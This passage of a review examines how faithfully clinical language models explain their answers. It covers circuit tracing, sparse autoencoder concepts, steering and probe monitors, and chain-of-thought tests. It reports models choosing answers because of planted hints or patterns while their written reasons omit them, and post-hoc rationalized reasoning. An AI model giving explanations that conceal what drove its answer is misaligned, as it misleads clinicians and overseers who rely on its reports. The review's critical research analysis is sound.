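1. Features for pregnancy, right-sided abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests become active.
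2. Together they activate features for pre-eclampsia, a word that does not appear in the prompt. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure.
3. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts also become active, as an alternative diagnosis.
4. The pre-eclampsia features activate features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers.

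The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. This change is direct evidence that the diagnosis influenced the answer. A clinician could use this kind of explanation because it links findings to a diagnosis, shows their relative weight and names the alternative.

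This was a textbook case, and the graph was harder to interpret for a more ambiguous one. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, giving the reason that it would change the urgency of the investigation. In the graph, the breathlessness and ankle swelling fed into features for heart failure, as expected. But features for acute coronary syndrome, the urgent diagnosis, received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or responding to the urgency.

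They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method loses information at several stages, so no single percentage describes its coverage. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these losses. On an 18-layer model smaller than Haiku, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts in a set that excluded the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. Pruning the graph removes about nine-tenths of its nodes and a further 20% of the behaviour it explains.

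The original graphs also show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model's attention moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention patterns to the method. The time needed to interpret a graph is another obstacle to clinical use. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and a discharge summary can run to thousands.

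### Organ-system concepts in eleven open models

A few traced prompts cannot show how common such concepts are. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) searched for clinical concepts in eleven open Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,617 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Medical coders had already given each admission diagnosis codes from ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10. The researchers grouped the notes by main code into 17 disease chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory diseases.

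For each chapter, they looked for the single autoencoder feature that best separated its notes from the rest, choosing features on half the notes and testing them on the other half. They measured separation by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a random note from the chapter scores higher than a random note from outside it, with 0.5 being chance. At the best layer, single features reached 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Probes that used all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so a single feature often captured most of the information a probe could use.

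The ten best features for each chapter responded to more than the name of a disease. In the Qwen models, a diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction", activated only two or three of the ten, and notes from a neighbouring chapter activated fewer than one on average. However, as in the ARDS study, the discharge summaries stated the final diagnosis, so a feature could separate the notes partly by responding to the diagnosis.

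To test whether the models used these concepts, the researchers asked them to choose a note's chapter from 17 lettered options. They built a direction for each chapter from the features that were more active in its notes, and added the direction for the correct chapter just before the model answered. They planned four controls:

- directions built after shuffling the chapter labels, to check that the procedure itself did not create the effect;
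- the direction for a wrong chapter;
- random directions of the same size;
- the direction that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter, to check that steering did not simply promote "H" or "I".

In the four Qwen models that could do the task, steering raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.04 to 0.07, from starting values between 0.38 and 0.58. Random directions raised it much less or lowered it, and the letter direction did not reproduce the effect. The paper gives no figures for the shuffled labels or the wrong chapter in this task. In the six Gemma models, the rise was at most 0.02, and in two of them it could have been zero.

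The paper also reports a "chapter-specific" effect, which is the effect of the chapter direction minus that of random directions. This subtraction can make a small benefit look larger. In one Gemma model, steering with the chapter direction raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.006, but random directions lowered it by 0.035, so the chapter-specific effect was 0.041.

The same experiments show that a concept can be readable from a model's activations even where changing it has little effect on the answer. In one Qwen model, two groups of layers separated the chapters about equally well, but varying the strength of steering changed the probability of the correct letter by 0.283 in one group and by only 0.022 in the other. In a more extreme case, the medically trained model II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98% of notes and was right on 6.2%, yet its activations separated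 the correct chapter from the others more clearly than those of any other model. Steering raised its probability of the correct letter only from 0.062 to 0.135.

Flaws in the notes and answer options may have affected these results. The published counts by chapter add up to 9,217 notes rather than 8,617. The prompt also paired several chapter names with the wrong code ranges, which could have lowered the models' accuracy before any steering. For example, it gave circulatory diseases the codes 460–519, the ICD-9 range for respiratory diseases.

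Steering had a smaller effect when the models wrote diagnoses as free text. Across three models, each tested on 1,624 notes, it produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. For every note, the researchers steered the model towards the true chapter, which revealed part of the answer. They argue that a hospital often knows the relevant specialty in advance. But a patient on a heart ward may have pneumonia, and steering towards the wrong chapter made the diagnoses worse.

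### What the two raters judged

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether activations could predict which answers clinicians prefer. One Qwen model answered orthopaedic questions with no assigned role, as a specialist in the relevant field, and as a specialist in another field. Two raters, a senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student who was not yet a doctor, then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which role, if any, the model had been given.

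The researchers had predicted that raters would prefer the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal activation. Excluding ties, the prediction was right for 55.7% of 194 judgements, which is compatible with chance. It was right for 66% of judgements in the half with the largest differences in activation and for 76% in the top quarter (38 of 50). The stated analysis plan mentioned dividing the results by type of comparison but not by size of difference. The significance tests treated the two raters' judgements of the same pair as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

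The prediction worked best when one answer was written in the wrong specialist role (64.3% when the other was written without a role). It was no better than chance when an answer in the right specialist role was compared with one written without a role (48.4%). Raters complained, for example, about "unnecessary hematology framing" in an answer about knee replacement, so the activation score may mostly detect answers that drift into another specialty. A clinician can see that drift by reading the answer. The study does not test the concepts as explanations, because the raters never saw them.

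### Whether an organ system explains a decision

The researchers chose broad chapters partly because they doubted that a model's activations would distinguish thousands of individual codes. Sparse autoencoders also tend to absorb narrow concepts into broader features. Searching for broad chapters is more likely to succeed, but the result is less useful to a clinician.

ICD-9 puts pre-eclampsia in the chapter on pregnancy and childbirth. A display that read "pregnancy: high" would be correct for the woman in Anthropic's example, but also for a woman with morning sickness, so it wouldn't explain why the model asked the first woman about her vision. On the charity's forum, the chapter on mental disorders would probably be active for almost every post, including those the model labels "no concern". The chapter can't distinguish those posts from ones labeled "ideation", in which the writer has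 thought about suicide.

An organ-system concept can help answer coarser questions, such as whether a model has started to treat an orthopaedic problem as a blood disease. But most clinical decisions depend on differences within a chapter, and the study did not test whether the models represent those differences.

### Naming features and removing shortcuts

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used finer concepts to change how a model learns. Their models read discharge notes for intensive care patients and predicted who would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Such models can learn shortcuts from a note's layout.

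They trained sparse autoencoders on 200,000 notes, with 8,192 features in the main versions, and named the features automatically:

1. For each feature, a program collects the ten passages that activate it most.
2. A Gemini language model describes what the passages have in common, assigns a category, judges whether the concept relates to mortality, and suggests medical search terms.
3. A program looks up those terms in ICD-10, and the language model may choose codes only from the results.

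Roughly half the features received a code. The codes came from a search of a real list, so none were invented, but they could still be wrong, and no clinician checked the feature names. For example, the main results list "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, among the features that most raise predicted mortality. The appendix describes the same feature as worsening symptoms in general. Its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call the doctor after surgery. A clinician who saw "COPD exacerbation (J44.1)" beside a risk score could conclude that the patient had a lung disease that appears nowhere in the note.

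Mu and Chen suppressed a feature only if the language model classed it as a formatting or de-identification artifact in three separate runs. Examples include line breaks, tick-box notation and the placeholders that replace patients' names. At a chosen layer, they subtracted each of these features from the activations:

h̃ = h − Σ fⱼ W_dec[j]

The sum covers the suppressed features, and the rest of h is unchanged. They then trained the later layers on the altered activations, so those layers had to learn without the artifacts. The charity could try the same with the heading "Crisis", but a language model asked to sort the features might well class "crisis" as clinically relevant and keep it.

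The method improved some measures of accuracy but not others. The researchers compared eight versions with ordinary training, using two small models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. F1, which combines the share of deaths a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose in all eight at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, with the largest rise from 0.203 to 0.323. When each model used its own best cut-off, none of the gains was statistically significant and two versions did worse. AUC improved significantly in four of the eight, with the largest rise from 0.832 to 0.858. In that case, deleting the visible artifacts from the notes before training raised AUC almost as much, to 0.855.

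Predicted risks moved closer to actual death rates in seven of the eight versions, but the average gap was still 13 to 35 percentage points, in a group where fewer than 4% of patients died.

To check robustness, Mu and Chen applied the models to 42,548 older notes from MIMIC-III without further training. In each of four settings, the best version with suppression had a higher F1 than the ordinarily trained model, and the largest rise was from 0.222 to 0.331. But the notes came from the same hospital, and the autoencoders had already trained on 120,000 notes from the same database. The main reason to remove one hospital's artifacts is to help a model work at another hospital, and that benefit remains untested.

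The study provides better evidence that the features affect predictions. Blocking features related to mortality made the predictions worse, while blocking the same number of artifacts improved them. To explain individual predictions, Mu and Chen estimated each feature's contribution from gradients. They checked these estimates on 30 notes by removing each feature and measuring the effect, and the two rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.976).

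An explanation can score well on faithfulness without giving a sensible reason. As a clinician would expect, independent walking lowered the predicted risk of death and palliative care raised it. But in the full list, the feature that raised the risk most on average was a soft abdomen, a normal examination finding. The main table of top features omits it, though a developer would want to investigate it.

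### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu and colleagues ran their error-correction test on 400 written cases. Three physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard that needed action, such as an allergic emergency or a dangerous drug combination. Doctors had written 200 of the cases, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those contained a hazard.

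Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 (45%). The researchers then trained linear probes on Qwen's activations, and the best one separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. They call the 53-point difference between 98.2% and 45% a "knowledge-action gap".

That figure compares two different measures. AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards the model caught at one cut-off. Accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison, and it was about 96% for the probe and 70% for Qwen's answers. The probe had also learned from hundreds of cases labelled by physicians, while Qwen had only a prompt.

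The probe may have learned to recognize who wrote the text rather than whether it described a danger. Most hazards were in cases written by doctors and most harmless cases were real messages, so a classifier could get 320 of the 400 cases right from authorship alone. The probe's AUC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, which suggests that the probe relied heavily on differences in wording. Testing it separately on each source would help show whether it detects danger.

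Basu and colleagues tried four ways to turn this internal information into better answers:

- In Steerling-8B, they changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder at the middle layer and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to the average level seen in cases the model had caught.
- They used the "logit lens", which converts each layer's activations into word predictions, to find the layer where caught and missed hazards differed most. They then added the average difference between the two groups at that layer, a form of activation patching.
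- At the layer with the best probe, they added a "truthfulness separator vector", again the average difference between caught and missed hazards.

The table shows the best result for each method, with random controls where the researchers ran them. The figures for Steerling-8B cover only the cases written by doctors.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
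| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

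Changing Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and it made the model lose more hazards than it newly caught. Changing the autoencoder features had no effect on any result. Activation patching and the separator vector helped, but only at high strength. At strength 1, each led the model to catch as many new hazards as it lost. With the separator vector at its best, Qwen would have caught 80 of the 144 hazards (56%) instead of 65.

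Even this may be optimistic. The researchers calculated the separator vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they had no random control at strength 10. They also don't report how the vector affected the 256 harmless cases. A direction that makes the model recommend urgent care more often could send many of those patients to hospital.

Keyword scoring is another weakness. The program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained phrases such as "call your doctor", but not if it advised the care coordinator to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A broader list of phrases raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73% and cut the missed hazards from 79 to 39. About half the original misses were therefore probably scoring errors, and some "corrections" may have been changes in wording. Basu and colleagues point out that they scored answers the same way with and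 without steering, but this doesn't show which changes were clinically real.

The failure of the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence against the method in general. It learned from 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases, while Mu and Chen used about 410 million. It was also hardly sparse, with 1,455 features active for each token compared with 64 in Mu and Chen's main version. Changing 20 features out of 1,455 may have been too little to have an effect.

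### Why steering worked in one study and mostly failed in the other

The two steering studies reached conclusions that seem to conflict because they measured different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues knew the right chapter for each note and measured whether pushing towards it helped on average. They counted a rise of a few percentage points as success and concluded that concept directions drive their models' answers. Basu and colleagues used one direction for every hazard, counted how many wrong answers became right, and concluded that steering cannot reliably correct errors. Both groups found that information was easy to read at almost every layer and that changing it altered only a minority of answers.

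Some of the remaining difference probably comes from where in the network each study intervened and how strongly. In the Qwen models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, steering worked best between about 60% and 85% of the way through the network. Basu and colleagues applied their autoencoder features halfway through, without effect, and applied the two methods that helped at about 80%. In one Gemma model, a steering strength that had worked in a Qwen model changed only 13 of 1,624 answers, about as many as a random direction did (12). Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting how many answers changed at all, because an intervention that was too weak can look like evidence that a concept has no influence.

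The quality of the autoencoder may explain another disagreement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that directions built from autoencoder features worked better than a plain difference between group averages. In one Qwen model, the best gain was 0.038 with the features and 0.003 with the plain difference. For Basu and colleagues, only the plain differences worked. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had large autoencoders that other researchers had already trained, while Basu and colleagues had to train their own on 400 cases.

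All these models are small by current standards, with at most 30 billion parameters in the steering studies, so larger ones may respond differently. Neither study shows how a hospital would know which answers to steer. Basu and colleagues suggest not steering the model and instead using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. On the forum, the probe could flag a post that the model had labelled "no concern" and prompt the clinician to read it herself. The flag would not explain the model's label, and it would be most useful when the probe and the model disagreed.

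## Tests of whether a model's written reasons drove its answer

Probes and concept bottlenecks take a good deal of engineering to produce explanations in clinical concepts, whereas a language model can write such explanations without any. When asked why it labelled the forum post "ideation", the model replies in the vocabulary of a suicide risk assessment because it learned to write from human text, some of it clinical, and was later rewarded for answers that people liked. This training makes its reasons sound plausible to a clinician whether or not they had anything to do with the label, so their faithfulness remains an open question.

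Some models give their reasons after the answer, while others write a chain of thought first. Reasons written first can affect the answer, because the model uses them as input when it predicts the answer. But the post is also part of that input, so the model can still take the answer directly from the post.

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two faults in explanations. An explanation is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. The model's explanation of its label for the forum post had both faults. It omitted the heading "Crisis", which decided the label, and cited the sentence about killing oneself, which the engineer could delete without changing the label.

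### Planted biases and edited reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2023 that set the pattern for later tests. Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option the model had picked. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning instead. In one example, they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

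Later studies used a more obvious bias, a hint that names an answer. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Planting a bias works as a test because the tester knows what changed the answer. On an ordinary clinical question, nobody knows that in advance, so the tester has to measure the influence of everything in the vignette.

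### Causal concept faithfulness

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, worked out how to do this. For each concept in a question, they compare how much it affects the model's answers with how often the model's explanations credit it. On medical questions the procedure was:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the vignette, such as the patient's vital signs.
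2. For each concept, GPT-4o rewrites the vignette so that a reader can no longer determine it, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation presents as having influenced the answer.

The causal effect of concept C in question x is

CE(x, C) = average over edited versions x′ of Σ P(y | x′) × ln[ P(y | x′) ÷ P(y | x) ]

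The sum runs over the possible answers y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the edit leaves the answer probabilities unchanged and grows as they differ more from the originals. Suppose a model chooses option A 90% of the time and B 10%. If removing a concept changes this to 60% and 40%, the effect is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. A smaller change, to 77% and 23%, gives 0.07.

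The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of the model's explanations that credit C. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the two sets of numbers:

F(x) = corr(CE, EE)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means the explanations mostly cite the concepts that influenced the model's answers and leave out those that didn't.

One of the test questions describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure was 88/55 and her pulse 55. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented and "noted to be anorexic", insists that she is fat, and refuses intravenous fluid and meals. The model must choose the best long-term management from cognitive-behavioural therapy, in-patient psychiatric therapy, antidepressants and appetite stimulants. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Matton and colleagues give these results:

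| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that credit it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Mental status had a larger effect on the model's answer than any other concept in the vignette, but none of the fifty explanations mentioned it. All of them cited the vital signs, which had less than a quarter of that effect.

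There is some doubt about what the 0.32 measures. The vignette gives the patient's mental status in the same sentence that calls her anorexic, so an edit that removed slightly too much would also have removed the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

The score for the whole question is also less extreme than the table suggests. The correlation is almost exactly −1 for the three concepts shown, but the score over all the concepts in the vignette is −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22. The explanations may therefore have been worse than useless or merely poor. The estimate is uncertain partly because each question contains few concepts, so the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

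Averaged over the 30 questions in the sample, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap too much to show that the oldest model gives the most faithful explanations. Each score is a correlation, which doesn't depend on the scale of the effects, so 0.30 does not mean that 30% of the explanations were faithful. On the cheerleader question, the same three concepts had effects of only 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, so its answer hardly depended on any one of them, but the small differences between these effects still influence the score.

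### Removing cited concepts one at a time

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler test on more questions. They gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, the same collection of medical licensing questions that Matton and colleagues used. Each model answered and named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers then removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time and asked again:

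score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ all cited concepts

They report that only 23.3% of cited concepts were necessary. The score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. They call this a "correctness paradox" and take it to show that models can reach right answers through shortcuts and rationalize them afterwards. The 23.3% figure seems slightly too low, because weighting the two averages by the 716 correct and 184 incorrect answers gives 25%, as does averaging the six models' published scores.

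The larger problem is that a model may have used a finding even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a vignette contains at least three of five findings: fever, cough, crackles in the lungs, low oxygen and a shadow on the X-ray. One patient has all five, and the model cites all five. Removing any one leaves four, so the answer stays the same and the score is 0 out of 5, even though the explanation lists exactly the findings that the rule counted. Another patient has only three of the findings, and the model cites those three. Removing any one changes the answer, so the score is 3 out of 3. The model and the quality of its explanation are the same in both cases, but the score is lower for the patient with stronger evidence of pneumonia.

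*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes the same point about steps in a chain of thought. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, removing one step can break at most 1/k of them. A model that reasons by several routes therefore looks as though its written reasoning did not affect its answer.

Redundancy would also produce the correctness paradox, even if models used no shortcuts. Models tend to be right when several findings point to the same diagnosis, and removing any one of those findings then leaves the answer unchanged. When the evidence is thin or mixed, models tend to be wrong, and a small edit can change the answer. The other results of Bolla and colleagues are equally consistent with redundancy. Scores rose with question difficulty and fell as a model's answers became more consistent from run to run (rank correlation −0.466).

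Chance is another explanation for some of the changes. If a model picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, it will disagree with itself on 32% of repeated questions when nobody has removed anything. Bolla and colleagues put each unedited question to each model ten times, and the share of runs that agreed on an answer averaged from 73% for OpenBioLLM to 96% for MedGemma. Their score makes no allowance for this variation. They also measured how often answers changed when GPT-4o-mini reworded a question without meaning to alter its content:

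| Model | Answer changes after removing a cited concept | Answer changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32 billion parameters) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason did. Rewording alters more of the text than deleting a phrase, so it is not an exact baseline. Still, when removing a reason has no more effect than rewording, that effect is hard to attribute to the concept removed. Noise would also raise the score most for wrong answers, since models' answers vary most on the questions they get wrong.

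Another problem arises when a model cites a concept that the vignette never mentions. The researchers' worked example is a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single overriding great vessel. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The model inferred both from the case, which mentions neither, and hypoparathyroidism is practically the answer itself. Yet the researchers count both as "genuinely causal" because the answer changed after the step meant to remove them. Since there was nothing to remove, the change must have come from chance or from an edit to something else, such as the answer option. Without these two concepts, the score for this question drops from 3 out of 5 to 1 out of 3.

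A clinician would want an explanation to name DiGeorge syndrome because it links the findings to the answer. Deleting words from a vignette cannot test whether the model relied on such a link. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the pre-eclampsia case by suppressing the diagnosis inside the network.

Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues may remain after a concept is removed, which can make their score too low or too high. They suggest removing several concepts together, which would be much more informative. If a model still diagnoses pneumonia after all five cited findings are removed, redundancy among those findings cannot be the reason.

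The comparison between models is more reliable because it doesn't depend on removal. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers and shared 9.3% of their concepts. Different wording for the same finding probably accounts for some of this. Even so, a hospital that asks two models for a second opinion can't assume that they have the same reasons when their answers match.

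### Tests on newer medical and reasoning models

Most of these results come from models that are small or several years old. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each supported by a quotation from the question, and the researchers blanked out one step's quotation at a time. About 10% of the removals changed the answer.

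Redundancy could explain that figure too, and Afolabi and colleagues call it a lower bound because it misses steps that matter only in combination. They give more weight to the finding that removals turned wrong answers into right ones at a higher rate than they turned right answers into wrong ones. The difference was 28 percentage points for GPT-5, but GPT-5 had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so the higher rate applies to a very small group. Removing the evidence lowered overall accuracy by 2 points for GPT-5, 1 for Claude and 5 for Gemini, as expected if the models were using it.

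Their experiment with hints is more convincing. When the prompt ended with a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. They counted these mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle acknowledgements. Redundancy cannot explain the omissions, because the drop in accuracy shows that the hints changed the models' answers.

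In clinical practice, the hint would be a diagnosis suggested in a referral letter, or by a clinician who types "I think this is anxiety" before asking for the model's view. If the model agrees and lists the patient's symptoms as its reasons, the clinician may not realize that it is repeating her opinion rather than giving an independent one.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tried to get around redundancy by examining the reasoning as well as the answer. They edited clinical details in questions from four medical benchmarks, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% they did not both find reason, in the edit or the context, to reject the original answer. An unchanged answer was therefore not evidence of bad reasoning, but a careful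 chain of thought should still reflect the new detail. In the eleven models whose reasoning they could read, it did so in only about one case in ten, according to their word-matching rule. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. For example, when Llama 3.1 was asked about preventing chronic mountain sickness, it reasoned about acute mountain sickness.

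This is a serious fault in a clinical assistant, but it is not clearly unfaithfulness. If a detail doesn't affect the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is consistent with the answer, and the method of Matton and colleagues would count that in the model's favour. The 72.9% mostly measures how often models overlook or disregard details.

Xu and colleagues have better evidence on whether the reasoning contributes to the answer. They cut, reordered or altered the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Accuracy barely changed, staying within 1.6 points for 11 of 14 models. Asking for a chain of thought also didn't improve accuracy over asking for the answer alone (a median difference of −0.4 points across nine models). On these questions, the models evidently didn't need to reason in writing. The researchers call such reasoning "decorative" and note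 that this is a weaker charge than calling it unfaithful. Decorative reasoning may still describe correctly what the model did, or help a clinician check the answer.

Two of the 14 models were specially trained in reasoning. They wrote much longer chains of reasoning, but corrupting those chains had much the same effect as it did for the other models. However, these two models had about 8 billion parameters each, and all the questions were multiple-choice. A model might depend more on its written reasoning in long cases that it cannot answer immediately.

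Developers publish little that would show whether current models' written reasons drive their answers. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness evaluations but use different methods, Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports, and no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

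### Ablating concepts that the reasoning and the answer share

Removing text from a question or a chain of thought leaves the tester guessing about what happened inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked there directly with sparse autoencoders, the networks that split a model's activations into nameable features. They ran each question twice, once with the model answering immediately and once with its chain of thought in the prompt. At the position where the answer appears, they recorded which features were active in each run. They then subtracted the features common to both runs from the activations h of the immediate answer, in the same way that Mu and Chen removed formatting artifacts, and measured how far the probability of that answer fell:

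Δp = P(answer | h) − P(answer | h′)

Here h′ stands for the activations after the subtraction. A large Δp means the answer depends on features that are also active when the model has reasoned in writing.

In five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen active features, which had almost no effect. It lowered the probability nearly as much as removing the most strongly active features. The effect of removing shared features was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers. Counting how much the two runs overlapped was a poor substitute for this test, since cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, against 50% by chance.

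Wang and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they interpret a large Δp as evidence of a faithful chain of thought. Both runs contain the same question, and the study included only cases in which both gave the same answer. Features for the content of the question would therefore be active in both runs and would matter to the answer even if the chain of thought had no effect on it. The researchers did rule out features that merely encode the answer, and they found similar effects when they removed the shared features from the run with the reasoning. But they never compared a chain of thought that the model relied on with one that it ignored, and a test of faithfulness must be able to distinguish the two.

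Wang and colleagues also observed that some shared features that mattered to the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning, which bears more directly on clinicians. Lindsey and colleagues had found a simple case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a memorized table, but when asked how, it described carrying the one. Wang and colleagues used no clinical tasks. A review of methods for assessing clinical reasoning, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and found no clinical study that measured how far a model's written reasoning departs from its internal processing.

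### "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" and the replies to it

Barez and colleagues combine these points to argue that a chain of thought alone cannot explain a model's decision. A network does many things in parallel and can often reach an answer by several routes, while a written explanation is a single sequence that describes one route at most. For an explanation to be faithful, they require that its steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on the stated reasons and not on something hidden, that no critical influence be missing, and that the reasoning be correct by the standards of the field.

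The last condition doesn't belong with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason badly, and they call correctness "not a strict requirement", but they then treat all four conditions as necessary. By that definition, a model that mistook a death wish for a plan and reported its mistake accurately would be unfaithful, even though a clinician would find that report very useful.

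They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the central claims depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. This sample is small, but they checked its classifications by hand.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that tests with hints count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any short account of a huge calculation must leave things out. For some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they were allowed longer outputs, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Barez and colleagues answer that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.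 For a clinician, whether an explanation is unfaithful or only incomplete matters less than whether it omits something that decided the diagnosis, such as a sentence in the referral letter.

A stronger reply comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and they measured whether it does. A model receives, for instance, a short profile of a man with chest pain, predicts whether he has heart disease and explains why. Another language model, the predictor, sees this answer and the profile of a second patient who differs in at most two features. It guesses what the first model will say about him, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

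normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5/20, or 25%.

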